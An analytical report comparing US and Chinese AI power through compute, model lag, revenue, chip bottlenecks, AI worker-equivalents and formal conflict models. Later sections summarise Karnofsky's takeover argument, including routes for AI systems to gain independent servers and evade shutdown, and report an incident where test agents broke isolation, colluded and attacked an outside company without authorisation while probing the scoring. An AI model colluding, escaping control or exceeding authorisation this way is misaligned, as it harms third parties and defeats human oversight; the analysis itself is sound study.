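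How much a lag of six and a half months matters depends on the pace of progress. If some ability doubles every year, the leader has about 1.5 times as much of it as the follower, or three times as much if it doubles every four months. The estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that keeps its best model to itself has a longer lead than the estimates show.

The lag is also shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. According to an analysis that Heffernan attributes to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would by itself put China about 13 months behind. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate a stronger model's answers, is estimated in the same analysis to close roughly half of that gap. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as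 many chips. The comparison works if each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, because a fourfold increase is two of the four doublings in a sixteenfold advantage and so makes up 6.5 of the 13 months.

It is uncertain how much distillation contributes, because the estimate depends on the compute ratio. Epoch AI's figures for where chips have ended up imply a sevenfold advantage rather than a sixteenfold one. If the same relationship between compute and lag holds, China would be about nine months behind, and distillation would have to account for less than three months. More efficient training methods could also explain part of the difference. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months, while the Chinese government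 calls the accusations of improper distillation unfounded.

China's advantages in other inputs have not made up for its lack of chips. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two thirds of it, and that more power is of little use to an AI developer without chips. Many top researchers are Chinese, but of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

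The lead moves between firms much more often than between countries. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Arena ranking for most of the site's first year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Models from Google and xAI have since held first place too. An American firm has led almost throughout.

### How open models spread

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without the developer's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access instead.

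Open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. This is close to China's overall lag, as expected, since the best open-weight model on that measure, GLM-5.3, comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The open-weight lag is a rough estimate of how long a capability stays with a few closed developers before anyone with enough chips can use it.

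Releasing a model's weights spreads the model but not the chips needed to run it. The journalist 张 (Zhang) reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* that on 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and began selling access to it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Within a day, 12 other companies were offering it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on the site fell from 88 to 22 percent, while total use of the model grew by 17 percent. DeepSeek likewise receives only about 8 percent of what customers are estimated to spend on its models.

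Much of the income therefore goes to the companies that own or rent the chips. Developers have started to ask for a share. The licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot has sought up to 30 percent of related revenue from American cloud companies. It isn't clear that such terms are enforceable, because the law is unsettled on whether weights can be copyrighted.

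Open release can still benefit a developer or its government in other ways. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that cheap open models help China use AI in factories, logistics and robotics. But a developer can't withdraw published weights from a customer, so wide use of an open model gives its maker less control than wide use of a closed one.

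### Revenue

Revenues can be added together across companies, unlike benchmark scores. AI companies' revenue is usually given as annualised revenue, or run rate, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. The table combines unaudited estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group, as China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports them, with unaudited estimates from 张's account of Epoch AI's research.

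| Company | Annualised AI revenue, about September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 to 1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese companies together earn about $11 billion from AI, or 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access, so they leave out what AI adds to the companies' advertising and other businesses.

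Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it has filed accounts for a public share offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Auditors have to check the annual figures in an American prospectus but not the quarterly ones. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The $40 billion figure for OpenAI was already circulating in August and could be well out of date, given how fast these companies grow.

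Run rates make a fast-growing company look larger than its accounts do. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts Anthropic's run rate at $71 billion on 30 September 2026. Its actual revenue over the previous year was about half that, or $35 billion, estimated by adding roughly $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025 to the nine-month figure. The companies' sales figures may also include money they pass on to others. According to The Decoder, Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has to give Microsoft 20 percent until 2030.

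Revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because the models are cheap. A task costs between 4 and 50 cents on a Chinese model and $2 to $4 on Claude, according to figures in Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). If every task sold for 25 cents at the six Chinese companies and $3 at Anthropic, the Chinese companies' $11 billion in revenue would represent 44 billion tasks and Anthropic's $65 billion would represent 22 billion. Real sales are more varied, and customers presumably pay more for Claude because it does some tasks better.

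All of these sums are small compared with world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 is 0.07 percent of that, and all eight companies in the table together come to about 0.1 percent. No company in any industry takes in as much as 1 percent, or $1.2 trillion. Walmart and Amazon have the highest sales, at about $700 billion a year each, or 0.6 percent. These percentages overstate the companies' shares of world output, because GDP counts only the value that each business adds, while revenue includes what it pays to suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and, by Epoch AI's count, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure.

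These shares could grow quickly, though their growth has already slowed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 144 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by 47 percent between the second and third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports this slowdown. If revenue kept growing at 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic's run rate would reach 1 percent of today's world output in just under two years. To get there, the company would need far more chips, and other companies control the chip supply.

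### Bottlenecks

A firm with a tiny share of world output can have great leverage if others can't do without its product. "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how states exploit such dependence. Global networks of finance, information and production tend to develop hubs through which most traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what others do there or cut them off. For example, in 2012 European law forced SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect Iranian banks.

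The most advanced AI chips depend on several such hubs in a row:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced processors, including Nvidia's.
- SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

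ASML's annual sales are only about 0.03 percent of world output, but no chipmaker can replace its EUV machines. The American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China's main chip foundry, SMIC, therefore has to make advanced chips with older equipment. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that only 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's.

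A firm's overall market share can mislead, as it does for computer memory. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had 9.5 percent of world revenue from DRAM, the standard type, in the second quarter of 2026, but it makes very little of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. It has started producing a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, and only a fifth of that output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei put Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026, and that the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. An AI chip is of little use without enough memory, so the supply of the scarcest part limits how many useful chips a firm can make.

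Bottlenecks differ in how fast a cutoff takes effect. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once. If TSMC stopped deliveries, its customers would run short of new chips within months. If ASML stopped, TSMC could keep using the machines it has, and the damage would grow as those machines needed parts and plans for new factories failed. Neither TSMC nor ASML could switch off chips already in data centres, so their leverage is over the growth of computing capacity.

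Governments have more say than the firms over how this leverage is used. American export rules reach foreign factories because those factories depend on American technology, and TSMC relies on equipment from the United States and its allies, as the AI Futures Project points out. In January 2026, the American government agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which it had previously restricted. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that this rule could give Chinese laboratories about four times as much compute as China could make for itself that year. The Chinese government then told its companies to hold off buying, to protect domestic chipmakers, so the offer gave the United States little leverage.

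Using leverage also weakens it, because customers look for substitutes and the seller loses their business. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a full separation in which American chip companies lose all their sales to China and foreign competitors pick up some of them. China also has hubs of its own. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that American electronics depend on Chinese circuit boards and may soon depend on older types of chips made there.

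Further restrictions are now starting to show how much of China's position depends on foreign supply. Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of the compute they use from abroad and get another fifth from smuggled chips, according to estimates cited by Hindustan Times. After the United States announced new controls in late 2026, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said it would train its models more slowly. Large companies have stockpiles, so the effect on China's lag may take months to appear.

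### Exposure to a supply shock

Chip imports understate a country's exposure to chip shortages, because chips also arrive inside other goods. Suppose a carmaker spends 1 percent of its revenue on chips and another 10 percent on electronic parts, and chips make up a fifth of the cost of those parts. Its direct exposure is 1 percent of revenue, and its total exposure is 3 percent.

Economists trace such links with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. If *A* is the table of purchases per dollar of output, the total requirements are

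*L* = *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹

The identity matrix *I* stands for the final goods, *A* for their direct inputs, *A*² for the inputs to those inputs, and so on. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) used this kind of data in *Hidden Exposure* and found that the United States depends on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, much more than ordinary trade statistics suggest. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* applies the approach to chips, using OECD tables that separate them from the wider electronics industry.

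Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables and modelled two disruptions, a shock to supply from Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies. China is probably more exposed because it assembles much of the world's electronics and so needs many imported chips. The ratio measures only relative risk, so it would be the same whether the United States and China stood to lose 1 and 2.7 percent or 4 and 10.8 percent.

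A separate estimate points in the same direction but shows a smaller difference. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloomberg Economics expects a war over Taiwan to cut China's GDP by 11 percent and America's by 6.6 percent in the first year, a ratio of 1.7. War would disrupt trade and financial markets as well as chip supplies, so the two ratios don't measure the same thing. Because America's economy is larger, the two countries would lose about the same amount of output, each a little under 2 percent of world GDP. South Korea would lose 23 percent of its own GDP, even though its memory makers control one of the bottlenecks.

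Neither ratio applies directly to AI. Input-output tables value a chip at its price, which understates the loss when a factory can't replace it. American AI developers also depend heavily on Taiwan, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists this as a business risk. A blockade of Taiwan that damaged China's economy more than America's could still slow American AI more than Chinese AI, because Huawei's processors come from a foundry in China.

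### Where the rankings disagree

The table ranks the two countries and the five firms separately. For countries, the compute column shows where the chips are, and for firms it shows who used them at the end of 2025. The order in the last column is a judgement, since leverage has no common unit.

| Actor | Compute | Model lag | Annualised model revenue | Bottleneck control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st (72%) | 1st (none) | 1st (over $100 billion) | 1st (export rules, chip design, equipment) |
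| China | 2nd (10%) | 2nd (about 6.5 months) | 2nd (about $11 billion) | 2nd (circuit boards, older chips) |
| OpenAI | 1st (11%) | near the front | 2nd ($40 billion) | little |
| Google | 2nd (10%, DeepMind only) | near the front | no separate figure | 3rd (designs its own AI chips) |
| Anthropic | 3rd (7%) | near the front | 1st ($65 billion) | little |
| TSMC | very little | no frontier models | none | joint 1st (advanced processors) |
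| ASML | very little | no frontier models | none | joint 1st (EUV machines) |

The United States is ahead of China in every column, but no single ratio describes its lead. It has seven times China's compute and about ten times its revenue, and China matches its models roughly half a year later. The US lead in the last column also depends on allies, because the key factories and machines are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

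No firm leads on every measure. Anthropic had the highest estimated revenue in September 2026, but at the end of 2025 it had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It has since added chips quickly. Google would rank first for compute if the column showed ownership. TSMC and ASML would have very small shares of AI compute and model sales, but they could do more to stop the three developers from growing than any of those developers could do to stop the other two.

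## Estimates of how many workers AI systems amount to

Shares of chips and revenue are useful for comparing AI companies with each other, but not for comparing AI with the human workforce. For that, researchers convert computing capacity into worker-equivalents. One worker-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that does the work of one full-time human worker. The conversion puts AI systems on the same scale as the populations of empires, but it has many of the same problems as counting an empire's subjects.

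### Karnofsky's argument

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could overpower humanity through their numbers even if none of them was much cleverer than a person. His Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the premise that a developer trains a model once, at enormous expense, and can then run each copy cheaply. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies.

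Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much compute human-level AI might need. He assumed that a model able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer would arrive around 2036. Training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

10³⁰ FLOP / 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

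The compute used to train the system could run 300 million copies of it for a year each, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population of 5 billion. Karnofsky considered this only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware or find ways to run more copies on the same chips, and could soon number in the billions.

His result is in copy-years, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long training takes. If training takes a full year, the chips can run 300 million copies at a time. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 100 days as a common length. To finish in that time, the developer needs 3.65 times as many chips, which can run nearly 1.2 billion copies at once.

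The number of copies depends just as much on the compute needed to run each one. Karnofsky assumes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure with the same training compute would give 30 million copies instead of 300 million. He points out that her full set of central assumptions would give more copies than his, because it also includes a much larger training run. Both estimates are for future systems. *Counting AGIs* projects that the largest feasible training run in 2026 is about a thousandth of the size Karnofsky assumed, and that runs of 10³⁰ FLOP will become possible around 2034.

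### Estimates for particular companies

*Counting AGIs* includes three other estimates. The researcher Tom Davidson applied Karnofsky's reasoning to an existing model, GPT-4. He assumed that its training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. GPT-4 needs about 10¹² FLOP to produce a token (a piece of text averaging three quarters of a word), so the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counted 10 tokens a second as one copy, which gave 300,000 copies. He expected about 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

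Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 that the first human-level systems might amount to 100 million people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected millions of copies of a model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner assumed that the cost of running a model would stay flat as models improved, while Davidson assumed it would rise tenfold with each generation.

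The most detailed estimate of an existing workforce is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which considers GPT-5 in about September 2025. OpenAI then had around 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, and Epoch AI put their output at 19 trillion tokens a day. It converted tokens into workers in two ways:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, GPT-5's output equals the thinking of 80 million people.
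- On software tasks set by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, its output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

The conversion from METR's tasks is more convincing than the one from tokens, because it compares finished work, while the token conversion assumes that every token is worth the same amount of human thought. Epoch AI combined the two and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

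*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026), a rougher calculation on the personal website 01.me, puts the capacity of the world's AI chips at 6.8 million digital employees, or 0.7 percent of all knowledge workers. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, likewise estimates that existing chips could replace about 1 percent of knowledge workers, even if AI models could do every office task. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone is almost the same as 01.me's for the whole world, though OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents were only a few percent of world compute. Epoch AI must therefore have assumed far more human work per chip than 01.me did.

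### From chips to workers

All these estimates use some version of the same formula:

Worker-equivalents = inference compute × utilisation / compute per worker-equivalent

Inference compute is the rated speed of the chips used to run models, excluding those reserved for training and research. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Compute per worker-equivalent is the average number of operations per second needed to do one person's full-time work.

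OpenAI's inference compute at the end of 2025 is fairly well known. Its fleet was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, and Epoch AI found that it used roughly half of its compute that year for inference, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents. At 1 worker-equivalent per H100-equivalent, OpenAI's AI systems amount to 0.87 million workers, or 0.02 percent of a world labour force of 3.6 billion. At 10 worker-equivalents, they amount to 8.7 million workers (0.24 percent), and at 100, to 87 million (2.4 percent).

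The table applies the ratios implied by published estimates to the same 870,000. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Where a source gives only the FLOP needed to run a system, the table uses an assumed utilisation of 10 percent, within the 5 to 30 percent that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5.

| Source of the ratio | Worker-equivalents per H100-equivalent | OpenAI's workforce (millions) | Share of world labour force |
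|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's central running cost | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.005% |
| Epoch AI, low end | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.02% |
| 01.me, from 650 watts per worker | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.04% |
| Karnofsky's running cost | 2 | 1.7 | 0.05% |
| Epoch AI, median | 15 | 13 | 0.35% |
| Davidson's running cost for GPT-4 | 20 | 17 | 0.5% |
| Epoch AI, high end | 625 | 540 | 15% |

Uncertainty about the number of chips explains little of the uncertainty about how many workers OpenAI's AI systems amount to. The top of Epoch AI's interval for the size of OpenAI's chip fleet is less than twice the bottom, while the top of its interval for the number of workers is 750 times the bottom. People can make OpenAI look negligible or enormous by choosing among defensible ratios for converting computing power into workers.

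These percentages compare AI workers with human workers, so they aren't quite AI's share of all workers. The difference is trivial at 0.24 percent but would matter for a much larger AI workforce. If AI systems did the work of 3.6 billion people, they would equal 100 percent of the human labour force but make up only half of the combined human and AI workforce.

### Evidence from 2026

The ratio of workers to chips is rising, partly because of better hardware. The average H100-equivalent could run about 1.8 times as many agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks step by step) in mid-2026 as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's index of capacity for agentic inference. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the workload on which the index is based. In this workload, a model holds 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory and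 handles about 1,000 new ones per request, so memory limits the number of agents more than arithmetic does. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 on this index, though it counts as only about 2.5 times as many H100-equivalents. In a test with the model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 reached about half of what the index predicted.

Software is probably raising the ratio faster. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 study which found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the whole fall came from using less compute, a chip that did one person's work could do the work of ten people 11 months later and of a hundred in less than two years. But some of the fall must come from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, and developers tend to use such savings for more capable models, which need more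 compute for each task.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. An agent can work 168 hours a week and a person perhaps 40, so by hours alone the frontier figure is equivalent to about 140 to 720 million full-time workers, or 4 to 20 percent of the world's labour force. That would be the combined AI workforce of every company and country. The comparison also assumes that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's, which can't be determined from the amount of memory available.

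Token counts are a poor measure of how much work agents do. On OpenRouter, agents used an average of 7.3 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. But more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens were text the models had already read. Dividing the agents' total by a person's daily output would therefore count the same text as new work each time an agent reread it.

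Task length also affects the ratio. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Toby Ord's 2025 finding that an agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes about a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour ones. If it runs every attempt to the end, it needs 2 hours of running time for each finished one-hour task and 64 hours for each finished four-hour task. Each hour of useful work therefore takes eight times as much running time on the longer task, so the same chip amounts to one-eighth as many workers. The effect is much smaller for more reliable agents. By the same rule, an agent that completes half of its 16-hour tasks completes 84 percent of four-hour ones.

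### Why copies are not interchangeable with workers

Even an accurate ratio would be an average over very different kinds of work. An AI system may translate a document with a tiny fraction of the compute assumed to equal a person's day of work, and fail at another task however much compute it uses. A count of worker-equivalents adds together abilities that can't replace one another, just as a headcount of an empire treats a farmer and an engineer as equal.

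Better models can also give the largest owner a higher share of the AI workforce than its share of compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that a developer with more compute can run more copies and train a better model, so each copy does more. In its example, doubling both training and inference compute quadruples output. A company with two thirds of the compute would then produce 80 percent of the output if its only rival had the other third.

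Speed also makes a headcount ambiguous. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 percent of its compute. They would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, and could finish a long chain of reasoning 50 times sooner. But if each step requires a week-long experiment or a decision from a customer, thinking faster saves little time. The economist Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, argues that even millions of virtual researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing up a problem and combining the results.

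Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula from statistics shows how much independent judgement a group contributes when its members' errors are correlated:

Effective number of opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of members and *r* is the correlation between their errors. A million copies with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 10 independent opinions, and with a correlation of 1 they are equivalent to one. Correlated errors matter little when the copies answer a million separate customers, but a great deal when a company relies on some copies to check the work of others. They are also a military weakness, since an opponent who finds an input that misleads one copy can probably mislead them all. An advantage of copying is that a skill one copy learns can be passed to the rest.

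### Physical work and other scarce inputs

AI systems that run on chips can do only cognitive work, and most production also needs people or machines that can move things. A simple production function shows how much this matters. Let *C* be the amount of cognitive work and *P* the amount of physical work, both equal to 1 at the start, and let output be

*Y* = (½*C*^*s* + ½*P*^*s*)^(1/*s*)

The number *s* describes how easily cognitive and physical work can replace each other. At *s* = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and as *s* falls, each becomes harder to replace with the other. In the table, physical work stays at 1 and only cognitive work increases.

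| How easily cognitive work replaces physical work | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | Output with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (*s* = 1) | 5.5 | 500 |
| Fairly well (*s* close to 0) | 3.2 | 32 |
| Poorly (*s* = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Not at all (*s* very negative) | 1 | 1 |

When cognitive work is a poor substitute for physical labour, output can never more than double, no matter how many copies the company runs. The extra copies might still design robots or find ways to use less physical labour, which would raise *P* or change *s*, but that takes time and materials. The same formula applies to other scarce inputs, such as land, energy or laboratory equipment. A company with ten times its former cognitive workforce has ten times the power only if it can also get more of everything that workforce needs.

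Karnofsky expected AI systems to get around their lack of bodies by operating robots remotely, paying people or persuading them to help. This is plausible, since many powerful people do little physical work themselves. But the people who do that work can refuse, charge more or change sides, as Cortés's allies could have done.

### When AI systems form one collective

The 870,000 H100-equivalents in the conversion for OpenAI mostly serve the company's customers, who number around a billion. OpenAI can refuse service or change how its models behave, but at any moment customers are using copies of those models for millions of unrelated aims. The company could reassign the copies to a single project of its own, but it would lose most of its revenue. Until it does so, its share of the world's cognitive workforce overstates how much of that workforce acts for OpenAI.

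The number of copies is not evidence that AI systems could become a collective separate from the company that owns them. In his essay, Karnofsky supposes that they do and that they coordinate against humanity, then considers whether they would win. Some people object that no side could dominate because many companies and governments will have AI. He replies that a balance between them is no protection if the AI systems on every side share goals that conflict with human ones and are willing to work together. This reply is sound if one grants his premise.

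A set of AI systems counts as a collective of its own only if its members share an aim that lasts beyond the tasks their users set. They must also be able to act on that aim together, normally by communicating, although identical copies might sometimes coordinate by predicting what the others will do. The group must also control money, servers or other resources that the owner can't simply take back. Systems without a shared aim are separate tools, and if systems work together but their owner can shut them all down at will, their power is mostly the owner's.

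Independent resources are probably the hardest of these to get, and Karnofsky spends most of his appendix on them. He accepts that the ability to switch off servers would make things harder for AI systems. He suggests they might recruit people to rent property and computers for them, hide their activity on a company's own machines, or make a deal with a government for protection, though he calls these ideas speculative. If these ideas worked, the initial number of copies would matter less, because a single system with access to money and rentable servers could make more copies of itself.

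In August 2026 METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, attacked an outside company without authorisation. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged messages, and about 700 of some 1,200 joined in. Large numbers of AI agents can therefore act together when nobody has told them to. Counting every copy would still have overstated the size of the group that acted together by about 70 percent, since some 500 agents didn't take part.

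The incident is much weaker evidence of a lasting shared aim. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, an aim that came from the test itself. They were also working on similar tasks at the same time, whereas copies that serve different customers have less reason to agree. One incident can't show how often agents would join such an action or whether millions of them could keep cooperating. OpenAI could also switch off the computers these agents ran on.

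## Theory: when a larger share becomes control

Counts of chips, revenue and AI workers measure an actor's share of the resources that confer power. Formal models of conflict, voting and deterrence describe how that share translates into a share of outcomes, and their results differ widely. Depending on the model, an actor with 60 percent of the resources may win 60 percent of contests, nearly all of them, or no more than its weaker opponent.

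### Contest functions

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock used a simple formula for this step in a model of lobbying. If one side commits resources *x* to a contest and the other commits *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

*p* = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The exponent *m*, known as decisiveness, sets how much an advantage in resources matters. With a 60-40 split, the larger side's chance of winning is 0.60 when *m* is 1, 0.69 when *m* is 2 (3,600 / 5,200) and 0.88 when *m* is 5. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that *p* can also mean each side's share of a divisible prize.

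A low *m* means that luck and unmeasured factors decide much of the result. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest functions* (2013) that the contest becomes a lottery as *m* approaches zero, while the side with more resources always wins as *m* approaches infinity. A market in which customers can switch at once to the best product probably has a high *m*. An election has a lower *m*, because voters care about many things that money can't buy.

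Battle records suggest that *m* varies a good deal, with estimates of about 0.7 for seventeenth-century European battles and 3.4 for Second World War engagements. At those values, a side with a 60-40 advantage has a 57 percent chance of winning in the older battles and an 80 percent chance in the later ones. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because one uses numbers of soldiers and the other ratings of combat power. Jia and colleagues also warn that nobody can observe effort directly, that morale and logistics are hard to quantify, and that the sides change what they commit as a contest goes on. Any value of *m* for a future conflict with advanced AI is a guess.

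Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources, so 600 against 400 gives the same odds as 60 against 40. In Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference matters instead:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*y* − *x*)))

Under the difference formula with *k* at 0.04, a side with 60 units has a 69 percent chance of beating a side with 40, and a side with 600 has a 99.97 percent chance of beating a side with 400. If contests work this way, an actor could go from a modest advantage to near-certain victory without increasing its share of the world total. Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to fit fights on open ground between well-informed sides. He thinks the difference formula fits better where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the victors get tired or distracted.

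Under the difference formula, a side that commits nothing still keeps something, so it may prefer to give in. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units and gets 93 percent of the prize, while the second commits none and gets 7 percent. No battle takes place, so a data set of battles would not record this case, even though one side gets almost everything.

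Defenders often have an advantage too. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a version of Tullock's formula that gives the two sides different weights. If the defender would win 70 percent of the time with equal forces, and *m* is 2, a defender with 40 units has a 51 percent chance of beating an attacker with 60. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a little spending then deters an attack. Their welfare falls as offence gets stronger, but beyond some point it rises again.

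### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled the course of a battle in 1916. Let *x* and *y* be the numbers of fighters on sides X and Y, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which each fighter on X and on Y puts enemies out of action:

d*x*/d*t* = −*b* × *y*

d*y*/d*t* = −*a* × *x*

As both sides shrink, *a* × *x*² − *b* × *y*² stays constant, so X wins if *a* × *x*² is larger than *b* × *y*². An army's strength is therefore proportional to the quality of its fighters and to the square of their number. If 60 fighters meet 40 equally good ones, the larger side wins with √(60² − 40²), or about 45, fighters left. The smaller side would need fighters 2.25 times as effective to force a draw.

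The square law applies only if all the fighters on each side can reach the enemy and shift their fire from one target to the next. When they can't see their targets, as in guerrilla war, strength is proportional to numbers, and the side with 60 would finish with 20 left. Most of the Qing army of 1839 never met the British, so its total size is of little use in either version of the law.

Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's model corresponds to an infinitely large *m*, because in it the stronger side is certain to win. Real wars are less predictable: *Power, Capabilities, and Paradoxical Conflict Outcomes* (Maoz, 1989) discusses the repeated finding that militarily superior states can lose to inferior ones.

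### The paradox of power

Contest functions take the resources each side commits as given. But each side chooses how much of its wealth to commit, and the poorer side has reason to commit a larger fraction. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer contenders often improve their relative position for this reason, and uses the idea to explain why political struggles can redistribute income from rich to poor.

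In the standard model, each side divides its resources between arms and production, and the two then contest everything they have produced. A poor side can gain more by seizing part of the joint output than by adding to it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if both sides are equally productive, each spends the same amount on arms:

Arms = *m* / (*m* + 1) × average resources of the two sides

Suppose the sides have 60 and 40 units and *m* is 1. Each spends 25 on arms, so the richer side has 35 left for production and the poorer side 15. Together they produce 50, and the richer side can expect to get half of that, or 25, although it started with 60 percent of the resources.

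This equality holds only if the poorer side has more than *m* / (*m* + 2) of the richer side's resources, which is a third when *m* is 1. In that case, the richer side can have up to 75 percent of the total resources without getting a larger share of the output. Beyond that, the poorer side spends everything on arms and still can't match the richer side's arms. With a 99-1 split, the richer side spends only 9 units on arms and gets 90 percent of the output.

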